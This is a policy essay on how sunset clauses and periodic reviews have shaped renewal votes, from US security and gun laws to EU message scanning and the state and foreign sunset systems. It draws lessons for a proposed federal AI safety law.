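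The NRC sent its report three weeks before the deadline and recommended renewal. The Department of Energy's *Price Anderson Act Report to Congress* (2023) was more than a year late but still reached Congress almost three years before the Act expired. It recommends continuing the Act and keeping the "broad and mandatory" protection for contractors. The Department had asked the public for comments first, but it was reviewing a law that its own contractors relied on. The NRC was more detached, although fees from the companies it regulates pay for most of its budget.

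Congress renewed the Act in March 2024 for 40 years, to the end of 2065. The extension was one provision of a $1.2 trillion spending law that passed the House by 286 to 134 and the Senate by 74 to 24, so the votes don't show how many members supported the extension itself. Congress had asked good questions, but the extension will run long after the answers are out of date. The NRC studied the industry as it was in 2021, and nobody knows how many reactors or willing insurers there will be in 2050.

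A lapse of the Act would also have mattered less than a lapse under the June draft. If the Act expires, existing reactors keep their coverage and only new ones go without. When it lapsed for commercial reactors in 2002, nobody was building new ones, so little changed.

### The assault weapons ban

In September 1994 Congress banned the manufacture and sale of many semiautomatic guns with military-style features, along with magazines that hold more than ten rounds. The ban covered only new products, so people could still own and resell old ones. The ban was set to expire after ten years.

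Congress also wanted to know whether the ban worked. The gun-rights columnist Cramer notes that the law gave the Attorney General 30 months to report on its effects. The National Institute of Justice, the Justice Department's research arm, paid for the study.

Thirty months was too soon to judge the effects of the 1994 assault weapons ban. *Impacts of the 1994 assault weapons ban, 1994-96* (Roth and Koper, 1999) had only one full year of murder data from after the ban. It estimated that gun murders in 1995 were 6.7 percent lower than other trends would have predicted, but it couldn't rule out chance. It found no drop in murders with several victims or in wounds per victim, the outcomes the ban seemed most likely to affect.

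The law required only that one report, but the Institute paid for an update as the expiry date approached. *An Updated Assessment of the Federal Assault Weapons Ban* (Koper 2004) described the ban's success as mixed. Its summary reports that assault weapons' share of gun crimes fell by 17 to 72 percent across six cities. But through at least the late 1990s, criminals offset this decline by using other guns with large magazines, and those magazines were still easy to buy. Americans owned about 25 million guns with large magazines when the ban began, and importers brought in millions more magazines made abroad before the ban.

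The ban's effect on deaths was hard to measure, mainly because the banned guns had never been common in crime. Most studies put their share at about 2 percent of gun crimes before the ban, and none put it above 8 percent. Suppose there are 10,000 gun murders a year and 200 of them (2 percent) involve an assault weapon. If half of those killers would have used another gun, a perfect ban would prevent 100 murders. Chance alone would typically move a yearly count of 10,000 up or down by about that many. Gun murders also fell by roughly 40 percent between 1993 and 1999, mostly for reasons unrelated to the ban, so any effect of the ban was a small part of a much larger change.

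The Washington Times (2004) reported on the unreleased study four weeks before the ban expired. The story opened by saying that renewal would probably achieve little. Koper expected the effects of a renewed ban to be "small at best," but also said it was too early to judge the ban definitively because so many old magazines were still in circulation. Reason's *The Invisible Benefits of the 'Assault Weapon' Ban* took the study as confirmation that the ban had been pointless. A supporter of the ban could have cited the 72 percent figure just as accurately.

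Koper's report, dated June 2004, came too late to inform the Senate's vote on extending the federal assault weapons ban. That March, the Senate had voted 52 to 47 to extend the ban for ten years, as an amendment to a bill protecting gun makers from lawsuits. It then rejected the whole bill, 90 to 8, after the National Rifle Association turned against it. The House never voted on an extension, and the ban expired on September 13.

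Supporters have tried to bring it back ever since. The House passed a new ban in 2022 by 217 to 213, but the Senate didn't vote on it. Many later studies look at mass shootings, where these guns are more common, but such attacks are rare enough that researchers still disagree about whether the ban reduced them.

Congress had asked about violent crime, the outcome it cared about most, but the ban could barely affect that. It would have learned more from a study that also measured intermediate effects, such as how quickly the supply of large magazines was shrinking. If the supply had halved in ten years, a second decade might have been worth trying. If imports had kept it steady, Congress could have blocked them or dropped the magazine ban.

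### Chemical plant security

After September 11, officials worried that terrorists might attack a chemical plant or steal chemicals to make a bomb. Congress authorized the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards in 2006, initially for three years. About 3,200 high-risk sites eventually had to write security plans and admit federal inspectors. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, later ran the program.

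Congress renewed the program in 2014 and ordered reports on how well the Department was running it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) also reviewed the program several times. In 2018 the GAO found that the Department's new performance measure scored the security features that plants had added, but not how much less vulnerable the plants had become. A plant could raise its score by adding a fence even if an attacker would have come through the loading dock.

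The program expired in July 2023 even though the House had passed a two-year extension by 409 to 1, according to the American Coatings Association's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Update*. Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky blocked a motion to take up the House bill on July 26, and the Senate soon left for its summer recess. Industry had wanted the program to continue. The trade association's update includes a warning that a lapse could lead to a patchwork of state and local rules. The risk of such a patchwork is also the main argument AI companies make for preemption.

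CISA then published estimates of the lapse's effects. Chemical Facility Security News' *CFATS Lapse Impacts* (2023) lists 160 inspections a month that CISA couldn't do and 9,000 names a month that it couldn't check against terrorist records. CISA also lost the power to require physical or cybersecurity measures. It said that more than a third of its past inspections had found at least one gap in a plant's security. At that rate, more than 600 of the inspections missed in a year would have found a gap.

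These figures describe work that stopped, and it is hard to infer any change in risk from them. A gap could be an unlocked gate next to a tank of chlorine or an outdated training record. CISA hadn't published a breakdown that would let an outsider tell how many gaps were serious, and it had an obvious interest in the answer. Industrial Cyber's *CISA again prioritizes resilience in times of uncertainty for national chemical security* quotes the official in charge of chemical security urging Congress to bring the program back.

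The lapse could have tested whether the program was necessary, but it also stopped the inspectors from collecting the data. Evidence that plants kept up their security without inspections might have persuaded Congress that it could save the money. CISA could still offer voluntary help, but the plants that accept it are probably not the ones that have let their security slip. The program was still closed two years later, and no public study appears to have measured how security changed.

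The June draft has the same weakness, because the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would close when the duties on developers ended, leaving no federal office to see how developers reacted.

### Phone records

Section 215 of the 2001 Patriot Act let the FBI obtain business records relevant to a terrorism investigation. It had an expiry date, which Congress extended several times. From 2006 the government secretly used section 215 to collect records of nearly all Americans' phone calls. These records included the numbers, times and durations of calls but not the conversations. The National Security Agency (NSA) searched them for people in contact with suspected terrorists.

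The law required the Justice Department to report how often it used section 215. In 2012 it applied for about 200 orders, but a single order could cover every customer of a phone company, so the public couldn't tell from the count how large the program was. Some members of Congress could read a classified description before they voted on renewal. In 2011, however, the leaders of the House Intelligence Committee didn't pass it on to the rest of the House, so many members voted to renew a program they didn't know about.

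Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, exposed the phone records program in June 2013. The NSA's director responded that surveillance had helped disrupt 54 terrorist plots or other "events." That figure covered both the phone records program and section 702, a separate program that collects foreigners' messages, and most of the events had no connection to the United States. Officials later conceded that the phone records had been decisive in one case at most.

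The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency whose members could read classified files, reviewed the cases that officials had cited as successes and asked what investigators would have known without the phone records. In January 2014 the board reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had changed the outcome of an investigation. In seven years, the records had arguably helped to identify one previously unknown suspect. He had sent money to a Somali militant group but wasn't planning an attack, and the board thought the FBI might have found him anyway.

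Three of the five members recommended ending the program. The other two disagreed, partly because a program that has not yet stopped an attack might still stop one. That is a fair argument for any rule against rare disasters, but it isn't enough on its own to justify a program. After seven years, supporters should be able to point to something the program regularly does better than the alternatives, even if it has never stopped an attack.

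Section 215 expired on June 1, 2015. The next day Congress revived it in a law that ended bulk collection. The bill passed the House by 338 to 88 and the Senate by 67 to 32. Under the new law, the phone companies would keep the records, and the NSA could request those connected to a particular suspect. Besides the board's findings, Congress was responding to the public outcry over Snowden's leaks and a federal appeals court's ruling in May that section 215 had never authorized the program.

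The narrower program produced little, too. The board reported in 2020 that it had cost about $100 million and had only twice produced information that the FBI didn't already have. By then the NSA had shut the program down, after repeatedly receiving records it had no right to collect. Section 215 expired again in March 2020, and this time Congress didn't renew it.

### Section 702

In July 2014 the same board found that the section 702 program had helped to uncover plots and had given the government a good deal of information about how terrorist groups worked. The board had opposed the other program, so its willingness to defend this one made both findings more credible. Officials had combined the two programs' cases to reach the total of 54, so that total could not show whether one program was more useful than the other.

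Section 702 lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without an individual warrant. The collection includes messages from Americans who write to those foreigners, and the FBI can search it for those Americans by name. Critics want the FBI to get a warrant before it does so. In April 2024 Congress renewed the program for only two years, so the argument resumed in the spring of 2026.

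Congress missed its April deadline and passed short extensions instead. In *Keep Pushing*, Guariglia (2026) celebrated a ten-day extension as more time to demand a warrant requirement. At the end of April the House passed a three-year renewal, but it stalled in the Senate (Roll Call, *Where has all the FISA fire gone?*, 2026). On June 11 the House rejected another short extension, with 19 Republicans and all but seven Democrats opposed, and the authority lapsed the next day. In *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire*, Tucker (2026) described the failure as bipartisan.

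Evidence about what the program achieved had little to do with the outcome. Some Republicans held out for the warrant requirement. Democrats objected to Bill Pulte, whom President Trump had temporarily put in charge of the intelligence agencies. Trump then said he wouldn't approve a renewal unless Congress also passed his election bill.

The figure supporters used most was hard to interpret. House Speaker Mike Johnson had warned that "roughly 65 percent" of the president's daily intelligence briefing depended on section 702. If that is right, the program supplies a lot of information, but the percentage doesn't show how much of it the agencies could have obtained in other ways, or whether it changed any decision. The oversight board asked both questions when it examined the phone records.

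The lapse didn't have the effect supporters had predicted, because collection continued. In March the court that supervises the program had approved it for another year, and the government relied on that approval after the statute expired. Nobody has tested in court whether this is legal. Roll Call reported in July that Congress no longer seemed in a hurry to renew the statute. In November, Sledge (2026) reported in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that two senior Democrats on intelligence, Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, were pushing for renewal before January.

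The months without the statute have not proved it unnecessary, because the agencies kept collecting. A lapse can be evidence about a law only if the conduct the law governs changed.

### Scanning private messages in Europe

In December 2020 an EU privacy law began to cover messaging apps and webmail. Companies that had been scanning private messages for images of child sexual abuse no longer had a clear legal basis for it in Europe. In 2021 the EU adopted a temporary exception that allowed voluntary scanning until August 2024, while it negotiated a permanent law.

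The gap between the two provided some of the best evidence in any of these cases. Reports concerning the EU to NCMEC, the American clearinghouse for companies' reports of such material, fell by about 58 percent, according to its *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*. Abuse is unlikely to have fallen by half when the law changed, so some companies probably stopped looking. The drop shows that scanning produced many of the reports, but not how many of those reports led the police to a child or how many innocent people's messages the companies had to scan to produce them.

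The temporary law required companies to report each year on what they scanned and how often they made mistakes. Member states had to count the reports their police received, the children identified and the people convicted. The European Commission then had to assess whether the intrusion on privacy was proportionate to the benefit.

The data were incomplete and inconsistent. The European Commission acknowledged in its *Report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2023) that most member states had missed the deadline and that some had sent nothing. The law hadn't given companies a standard reporting form, so they counted different things. For 2021, Google reported 33 accounts, Microsoft reported 6,600 images and videos, and X reported 532,898 suspended accounts without making clear whether they were all in the EU or had anything to do with private messages. Only LinkedIn reported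 how much European material it had scanned.

Convictions had the same problem. The European Commission counted more than 2,000, but some countries' databases didn't record how a case had started. A conviction in a case that began with a neighbor calling the police could therefore look the same as one in a case that began with a scanned message.

The Commission concluded that it didn't have enough data to say definitively whether the law was proportionate. It added that it saw no signs that the law was disproportionate, and that "it appears that the Interim Regulation is effective." With so much of the data missing, only the conclusion about insufficient data is well supported. The Commission was also reviewing a law it had proposed itself, and it wanted the exception to last until its permanent law was ready.

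Four months later the EU extended the exception to April 3, 2026, and tried to fix the data. To Vima's *EU extends measure for SMS services to combat child sex abuse* reports that companies would have to present their figures in a clear format so that authorities could compile comparable statistics. But the Commission didn't issue the standard form until November 2024. Companies argued that this was too late, and none used the form for that year's report.

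As a result, the European Commission's *Report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025) had most of the same gaps, including in the companies' error rates for 2024.

| Company | Error rate, 2024 | What the company measured |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.54% | Flagged items that human reviewers didn't confirm, as a share of flagged items |
| Meta | 0.12% | Items restored after an appeal, as a share of all items it acted on |
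| LinkedIn | 0% | Successful appeals, as a share of appeals |
| Yubo | 13% | Cases flagged as grooming on which moderators took no action |
| Microsoft | None given | It said it had too little data |

These rates can't be compared. Meta's method counts every user who didn't appeal as correctly flagged. Users appealed about 76,900 of Meta's decisions in 2024 and won about 1,800 times. Dividing successful appeals by total appeals, as LinkedIn does, would give Meta an error rate of 2.3 percent, almost 20 times the figure it reported. Neither method is a good measure of how often the technology is wrong.

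The trends were also hard to interpret. The number of images, videos and other files concerning the EU that companies reported to the American clearinghouse fell from 5.24 million in 2022 to 2.65 million in 2024. Over the same two years, reports of adults soliciting children rose from about 7,700 to 106,000. The number of files may have fallen because people shared less material or because companies saw less of it. Meta, by far the largest source, started encrypting Messenger by default in December 2023, which prevents it from scanning the content of messages on its servers.

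In March 2026 the European Parliament voted 458 to 103 for a shorter extension, to August 2027, but talks with the member states then failed. On March 26 Parliament rejected the Commission's proposal by 311 votes to 228, and the exception expired on April 3. The European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online* (2026) reports both votes.

This lapse provided weaker evidence of the exception's effect than the first. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Snapchat announced that they would continue to "take voluntary action," according to Arab News' *EU warns urgent to patch legal gap on online child sex abuse* (2026). The Commission wouldn't say whether that was legal. If reports held steady that spring, it would be because companies ignored the lapse, so steady reports wouldn't show that the exception had made no difference.

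Parliament voted again in July, after the member states had adopted their own version of the exception. At that stage, Parliament could reject it only with an absolute majority of 360 members, as the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026) explains. The rejection failed with 314 votes in favor and 276 against, according to the European Parliament's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of the ePrivacy Directive*. Parliament then amended the text to exclude encrypted messages, and the member states completed their approval on July 23, according to the Council of the EU's *Outcome of the written procedure initiated by CM 3755/26* (2026). The new exception runs until April 2028, according to the IWF, a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse images from the internet.

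Opponents of the exception defeated it in March with 311 votes, but 314 votes were not enough to stop it in July. The evidence had hardly changed. However, supporters needed a majority to keep the exception in March, whereas opponents needed a majority to block it in July.

### Who held the evidence

All of these laws have lapsed at least once, and in most cases the lapse had little to do with reviewers' findings. The phone records program is the clearest exception.

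| Law | Who held the main evidence | Who reviewed it | Outcome of the latest deadline covered here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear liability | Reactor owners, insurers and regulators | The NRC and the Department of Energy | Renewed early, for 40 years |
| Assault weapons ban | Police and federal agencies | Outside researchers, too late for the Senate vote | Expired |
| Chemical plant security | CISA | The GAO, mainly on how the program was run | Expired |
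| Bulk phone records | The NSA and the FBI | An independent board with access to secret files | Congress ended bulk collection |
| Section 702 | Intelligence agencies | The same board, in earlier years | Lapsed, though collection continued |
| EU message scanning | Companies and national police | The Commission, which had proposed the law | Lapsed, then renewed in a narrower form |

Counting deaths or attacks wouldn't have settled any of these votes, because nuclear disasters and attacks on chemical plants are too rare, and murders with assault weapons were too small a share of all murders. The most useful evidence was about more common things that the law could plausibly change, such as the supply of large magazines or the number of cases in which the FBI learned something new from phone records. For an AI law, the closest equivalents are the weaknesses auditors find and the release decisions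 that change because of a test.

The phone records case also shows why someone outside the agency has to read the underlying files. The NSA's count of 54 events sounded impressive until the board examined the cases behind it. Public debate couldn't have done this, because the public didn't have the files. The EU had a different problem. The Commission was willing to publish the data it had, but nobody had made companies and governments collect the right data. Where police hadn't linked a conviction to a scanned message, an outside reviewer couldn't have made the link afterward.

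Under the June draft, Congress would rely on the Center for incident summaries, though the Center's own future would depend on the vote. It would rely on developers for cost figures, and they might want to keep preemption or get rid of the audits.

The reviewer also has to stay in operation long enough to finish the review. In January 2025, President Trump removed the oversight board's three Democratic members, which left it without the quorum it needed to issue reports as a board. Section 702 was due to expire a little over a year later.

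## How standing sunset reviews work

Most of the reviews behind those votes were one-off, each with its own questions. Some governments instead review each agency or regulation on a permanent schedule, every few years, whether or not anything has gone wrong. Texas and Colorado do this for state agencies and programs, which close unless the legislature votes to keep them. In Australia, many regulations expire after ten years. Britain requires reviews of many regulations, which usually stay in force even if nobody does the review.

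### Texas, step by step

The Texas Legislature created its sunset process in 1977. According to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025), 134 agencies and other bodies are due for review over 12 years. For most of them, state law sets a date on which the agency closes unless the Legislature passes a bill to continue it, typically for another 12 years. The commission that runs the reviews has five senators, five representatives and two members of the public. It has about 30 staff, according to the Texas Comptroller, the state's chief financial officer.

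A review takes almost two years. Agencies facing a decision in 2027 had to submit a self-evaluation in 2025, with performance data and any problems they thought the review should address. The commission's staff then study the agency and invite comments from anyone who deals with it. The staff keep these early comments confidential, even from the agency and the commission's members, so a business can criticize its regulator without much fear of reprisal.

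The staff then publish a report with recommendations. At a public hearing, they present the report, the agency responds and anyone can testify. At a second meeting, the commission votes on which changes to recommend. Those changes go into a bill, which the Legislature can amend, pass or reject. If no bill passes, the agency has up to a year to wind up its work. The June draft has no such wind-down period for the duties it places on AI developers.

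Staff begin every review by considering whether the state still needs the agency. They then consider 16 questions listed in state law. Some cover routine matters, such as how promptly the agency handles complaints. Others would suit almost any safety rule, such as whether the agency has achieved its goals, whether it could protect the public with less burden, and whether the federal government would step in if the agency closed. If the agency is a regulator, staff also check whether its performance measures fit its goals. That check could have exposed the weakness of the chemical security program's performance measure.

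A fixed review schedule can also bring up old rules that no one is pushing to change. When the staff reviewed the Texas Alcoholic Beverage Commission in 2018–19, they found that the state's alcohol laws had barely changed since 1935. The review led the state to cut the number of license and permit types from 75 to 36.

### The end of the Texas Lottery Commission

The final decision can differ greatly from a sunset review's recommendations. In 2024–25, for example, the Sunset Advisory Commission reviewed the Texas Lottery Commission, which ran the state lottery and regulated charitable bingo. The review found that the lottery's commissioners had often been passive about critical functions, leaving the agency without a clear plan and struggling to adapt. Legislators introduced two bills that would have continued the agency with reforms.

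The Legislature passed neither, so the agency closed on September 1, 2025. A separate law moved the lottery and bingo to the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation and included many of the reforms the review had recommended. It also set the lottery itself to expire in 2029, with a limited review before then.

The Legislature closed the agency after the review found it passive, but legislators were also reacting to a scandal. In April 2023, a group of buyers won a $95 million jackpot by purchasing nearly every possible combination of numbers. The scandal probably explains why the Legislature went further than the two bills. The review still mattered because it gave legislators a researched list of reforms to draw on when they decided to act.

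### What the Texas totals show

The commission counts 603 reviews since 1977. They led to 42 agencies and programs being abolished outright (7 percent of reviews) and another 54 being merged with others or moved elsewhere (9 percent). The shares of agencies affected are higher because the commission has reviewed many of them more than once. Usually, though, an agency continues with changes.

Since 2001 the Legislature has adopted 80 percent of the commission's recommendations for changing the law. In 2025 it adopted 76 percent of the recommendations on law and funding. These are high rates, but ten of the commission's 12 members are legislators, and they vote on which staff ideas to send forward. They can drop ideas that their colleagues would reject, and those ideas are never counted. The percentage also counts a minor change to an advisory committee the same as closing an agency.

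The commission's best-known figure is $1.1 billion in savings and extra revenue since 1985, or $17 for every dollar it received. A total like this can depend heavily on one forecast, as the 2025 results show. The commission expects its latest reviews to save about $135 million over five years. Nearly all of the savings come from the prison system, where staff found that placing inmates in rehabilitation programs took too long and cost too much. The Legislature told the prison department to write a plan for faster placement, and staff estimated that this would save over $147 million. Changes at two other agencies will add costs that offset part of the savings.

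The commission has already added the $135 million to its running total, although the prison department hasn't saved most of it yet. If placement doesn't get faster, much of the saving won't happen. The commission's earlier totals also relied on forecasts, mainly official estimates of each bill's effect on the budget. The total also includes "revenue gains," which can come from higher fees, so some of the state's gain may be a cost to the people who pay them.

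The reviews are cheap. The claimed savings of $1.1 billion, at $17 for every dollar spent, imply that the commission has received about $65 million in 40 years, or $1.6 million a year. That figure excludes the time agencies spend on self-evaluations and hearings. Even so, the process would pay for itself if only a tenth of the claimed savings were real.

The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, doubts that the process still limits government. It objects that sunset bills have become "must pass" legislation, which lets special interests use them to enlarge agencies. It wants the commission to focus on abolishing agencies and to have less power to change what they do. This criticism has some merit, but the foundation's remedy would also give up the most common result of a review, which is that the agency continues in an improved form.

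### Colorado's burden of proof

Colorado's legislature established its sunset process in 1976, a year before Texas. The process is meant to find the least restrictive regulation that serves the public interest, according to the Colorado Office of Policy, Research and Regulatory Reform's *2025 Sunset Review Public Utilities Commission* (2025). That office does the reviews and is part of the Department of Regulatory Agencies, which also contains many of the regulators the office reviews, including the Public Utilities Commission. The Texas reviewers work for a body made up mostly of legislators, so they are further removed from the agencies they study.

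Colorado law settles who has to prove what, which AI policy scholars still dispute. The statute, as FindLaw reproduces it, gives each agency "the burden of demonstrating that there is a public need" for it to continue. The agency must also show that its regulation is the least restrictive kind consistent with the public interest. Under this standard, a reporting duty would be easier to defend than a power to block a model's release.

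The first criterion in the statute is whether the program is necessary to protect public health, safety and welfare. The second is whether the conditions that led to the program have changed, and whether new conditions call for "more, less, or the same degree of governmental oversight." Other criteria include:

- whether a less restrictive form of oversight would work
- whether the agency's rules match what the legislature intended
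- whether the agency does its job efficiently
- whether the public, as well as the regulated industry, takes part in its decisions
- whether the program restricts competition
- whether the agency handles complaints in a way that protects the public
- whether the law needs changes.

The second criterion is especially useful because it can support either renewing a rule or ending it. A reviewer might find that a danger has disappeared, that it has grown, or that it has moved somewhere the rule doesn't cover. For frontier AI, a reviewer could find all three at once if developers had fixed one weakness while models became better at hacking and smaller companies learned to build models just below the law's computing threshold.

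The reports follow the criteria closely, so legislators can see which evidence supports which finding. To decide whether a program is necessary, the Colorado Office of Policy, Research and Regulatory Reform typically starts with a profile of the profession or industry, which may include economic data. The reports also cover the program's history to help judge whether conditions have changed.

Colorado also gives new programs less time than established ones, with a limit of ten years when the legislature creates a program and 15 when it renews one, according to the Colorado Office of Legislative Legal Services' *The Sunset Process*. In the 2025 session, Senate committees had a modest workload of ten government functions and six advisory committees to consider, according to Jackson (2025), in *2025 Legislative Session Sunset Review Hearings*.

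### States that gave up

According to an early report by the Sunset Advisory Commission, more than half of the states passed sunset laws within a few years of Colorado's. By 1990 about a dozen had repealed or suspended them. Legislators complained that the reviews took too much of their time and their staff's, and that too few agencies closed to justify the effort.

The figures from Texas can't show whether those states were wrong. States were more likely to keep the process where it worked well, so the surviving programs probably look better than the average state's program did. The Texas totals also don't separate changes caused by a review from changes the Legislature would have made anyway. Some of the 42 abolished agencies and programs may have been so clearly useless that a budget committee would have closed them without a review.

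### Australia's ten-year expiry

Australia's federal sunset system covers regulations and similar instruments, which ministers and agencies make under powers from Parliament. Many of these expire about ten years after registration, on either April 1 or October 1. An agency that still needs an instrument must make and register a replacement before that date (Office of Parliamentary Counsel, *Sunsetting of legislative instruments*, 2025). The Attorney-General must give Parliament a list of the expiring instruments up to 18 months in advance (Federal Register of Legislation, *Lists of Sunsetting Legislative Instruments*).

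An agency can replace an Australian regulation without a new statute, so a useful rule is less likely to lapse simply because a legislature ran out of time. Renewing the June draft's duties would take a new act of Congress.

The weakness of the Australian system is its exemptions. The 2003 law that created it listed 50 types of exempt instruments and let the government add more by regulation. The government first added six classes, a number that later grew to 58. In *Is 'sunsetting' limping off into the sunset?*, the legal adviser Stephen Argument objects most strongly to exempting the Migration Regulations, a huge set of rules from 1994 that affects millions of visa holders. They would have expired in October 2018, but the government exempted them in 2016, before a statutory review of the whole sunset system.

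The immigration minister argued that regular amendments already kept the regulations up to date, and that replacing them would be expensive and create uncertainty for visa holders. But if the regulations were up to date, replacing them should have been fairly easy. The government promised a review every ten years instead, but it didn't require anyone to publish the results. A Senate committee spent months questioning the exemption and then let it stand. The exempted regulations were among those with the largest effect on people's lives, and rules like that most need a review.

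### Britain's overdue reviews

Since 2015, British ministers who make a regulation affecting business have had to include a review clause or explain why a review isn't appropriate. The responsible department normally has five years to finish the review. The Regulatory Policy Committee, an independent watchdog, then checks whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

Departments often miss the deadline. They completed 72 percent of required reviews on time between 2016 and 2018, but fewer than 40 percent in the two years before September 2021, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *Is regulation working as intended?* (2021). The pandemic partly caused the drop, but the committee described the problem as long term. In an older National Audit Office study of a sample of regulations from 2005, 46 percent had received no evaluation of their effectiveness after four years, according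 to the UK Parliament's *What happened next?*.

In April 2025 the Regulatory Policy Committee (RPC) started to name the departments that were behind on their reviews. Its *RPC publishes league table of departments lagging on regulatory evaluation* (2025) counted 85 overdue reviews. Gibson (2026), in *Departments are still failing to meet their legal obligations to review regulations*, reported 47 by December and 40 by November 2026. The publicity probably helped, but a review can leave the list without being done. *Progress stalls on post-implementation reviews* (RPC, 2026) mentions one that left because of new legislation.

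Departments delay reviews mainly because they lose little by missing a deadline. *Are regulations achieving their objectives?* (Gibson and Kenche, 2023) explains that politicians get more credit for new policies than for reviewing old ones, and that a review might expose their mistakes. Stephen Gibson chairs the committee, so he has an interest in more reviews, but the missed deadlines support this account.

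Some reviews also come too late to affect the decision. In February 2021 the government decided to double the five-pence charge on plastic bags and extend it to small shops, three months before it finished reviewing the original charge. Even a timely review may change nothing. The Regulatory Policy Committee's *From review to reform* (2026) describes many cases in which a review made a well-supported recommendation to amend a rule and the department took no action.

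Australia has done much better with a similar review, which is separate from its ten-year expiry. Gibson and Kenche report that Australian agencies complete close to 100 percent of the required reviews. A government office publishes a list of outstanding reviews, and the prime minister presses ministers who are late. But Australia mainly requires these reviews for regulations with a substantial or widespread economic effect, so its agencies may have fewer to do.

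An expiry date can give departments a stronger reason to finish reviews. From 2010 the British government combined reviews with expiry dates, with a review usually due within five years and expiry within seven. A department that wanted to keep a rule had to review it first. But a deadline only helps if there are enough people to do the reviews. In 2022 the government proposed that thousands of laws inherited from the European Union should expire at the end of 2023 unless ministers chose to keep them. Officials couldn't review so many in time, so the government narrowed the plan to about 600 laws that it already intended to revoke, almost all of which were obsolete or duplicated other laws.

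| System | What ends without action | Usual interval | Who does the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | The agency or program | 12 years | Staff of a commission made up mostly of legislators |
| Colorado | The agency or program | Up to 15 years, or 10 for a new one | An office in the Department of Regulatory Agencies |
| Australia (expiring regulations) | The regulation | 10 years | The agency responsible for it |
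| Britain | Usually nothing | 5 years | The department responsible, with an outside check |

### Three years and a few companies

Standing sunset reviews mostly deal with agencies and occupations that change slowly, and their timetables wouldn't fit a three-year AI law. A Texas review lasts about 21 months, from the self-evaluation to the end of the legislative session. Since the June draft's main duties would last only two years, a review of that length would have to start three months after they took effect.

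Gibson and Kenche warn against reviewing a rule too early. After two years, a reviewer may be able to judge only how well the government introduced the rule, because its effects take longer to appear. They think a premature review can be worse than none, since it uses resources and can delay a better one. But waiting five or ten years to review frontier AI rules would mean judging them by models that nobody uses anymore. An early review could still establish whether auditors got the access they needed and whether anyone read the incident reports.

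Evidence about AI also goes out of date faster. Colorado's report on the Public Utilities Commission came out in mid-October, and Colorado programs up for renewal typically expire the following September. Hairdressing changes little in ten or eleven months, but AI can improve a great deal, as the Remote Labor Index scores show, so a report on AI would need an update shortly before the vote.

Occupational reviews also benefit from large numbers of cases. Suppose a state licenses 50,000 nurses, and complaints about them fall from 500 one year to 400 the next. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 30, so a reviewer could be fairly confident that something had changed. If serious incidents at five AI developers fell from five to four, the reviewer would learn almost nothing from the count.

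The self-evaluation would also be less useful. A licensing board can describe most of what a reviewer needs to know from its own records of exams, complaints and penalties. An AI regulator would have the reports developers sent it, but the companies would hold the test results, activity logs and records of release decisions. A reviewer who relied on the regulator's files would miss much of the most important evidence.

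Texas reviewers have more than four decades of experience. They have written model standards for licensing programs and can compare each agency with them. No equivalent standards exist for frontier AI regulators, and a general review office would need outside help to judge whether a safety test was sound.

Britain's commercial spaceflight rules may soon provide a closer comparison. The main ones date from 2021 and, like the AI proposals, regulate a few companies that use a risky new technology. The government's list, *Post-implementation reviews outstanding across government 2015 to 2026* (2026), shows that in April the Department for Transport had four reviews due within six months, three of them on spaceflight. By late November, four more of the department's reviews had become overdue, and Gibson reported that all four were only waiting for publication. The spaceflight reviews are probably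 among them. If so, they should soon show how officials judge safety rules after five years with very few launches.

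## How lobbying and anecdote sway renewal votes

Reviewers can finish on time and still have little effect on the vote, because legislators also hear from the companies and advocacy groups with the most at stake and remember whatever incident was in the news that month. An expiry date increases lobbying because it reopens a bargain that would have stayed settled under a permanent law.

### Why expiry dates attract lobbyists

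Kysar's *Lasting Legislation* (2011) bases this argument mainly on American tax law. In the early 1990s fewer than two dozen federal tax provisions had expiry dates. About a decade later more than a hundred did, and Congress kept renewing many of them for a year or two at a time.

Small groups with a lot to gain organize more easily than the public does. Suppose a tax break is worth $20 million to each of three companies and costs 300 million people 40 cents each. The public loses $120 million, twice what the companies gain, but only the companies have a reason to hire a lobbyist. They may need the lobbyist only once if the break is permanent, but they need one for every renewal if it expires every two years.

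Kysar thinks this suits lawmakers too. Campaign finance law limits how much a donor can give at one time, so a lawmaker can collect more from a company that has to keep coming back. Kysar quotes a member of Congress who was asked why the tax breaks weren't permanent and replied, "Why, I'd lose all my friends!" When President Obama proposed making the research tax credit permanent, after nearly three decades of renewals, Senate Republicans asked for another extension instead. These stories don't show how much of the lobbying would have happened anyway.

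Companies also lobby over permanent laws, and Yin (2009), in *Temporary-Effect Legislation, Political Accountability, and Fiscal Restraint*, suggests that lawmakers can get the same benefits by threatening to pass other legislation. Kysar answers that a threat to repeal a law is weaker than a threat to let one expire, because repeal has to pass both chambers and get past the president. Fagan and Faure (2011), in *The Role of Lawmakers, Lobbyists, and Scholars in the Normative Evaluation*, find Kysar's argument compelling for taxes but too broadly applied. Kysar's presumption against temporary laws is weaker for emergencies and experiments, and a first federal AI safety law would be at least partly an experiment.

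Lobbying can also be useful. *Sponsor's age* (2013), a chapter in Frank Fagan's book on expiring laws, lists getting more information from lobbies as one reason legislatures pass such laws. A developer that wants a rule renewed may have to disclose figures it would otherwise have withheld, though it will choose the figures that help its case.

A company that wants an audit requirement to expire also only has to block a bill, which is usually much easier than passing one, as a company must do to keep an expiring tax break. Under the June draft, however, developers that wanted to keep preemption would also need Congress to act, so safety advocates could demand the audits in return. They would lose that leverage if Congress voted on preemption and audits separately.

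### Sunsets that help a law pass

*The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions* (Berman, 2013) argues that expiry dates on security laws have had the opposite of their intended effect, because they help excessive laws pass and do little to correct them later. Legislators who worry about a new power accept it because it will expire. When the date comes, Congress doesn't seriously reconsider the power, partly because the threat hasn't faded as legislators expected and partly because presidents dominate counterterrorism policy.

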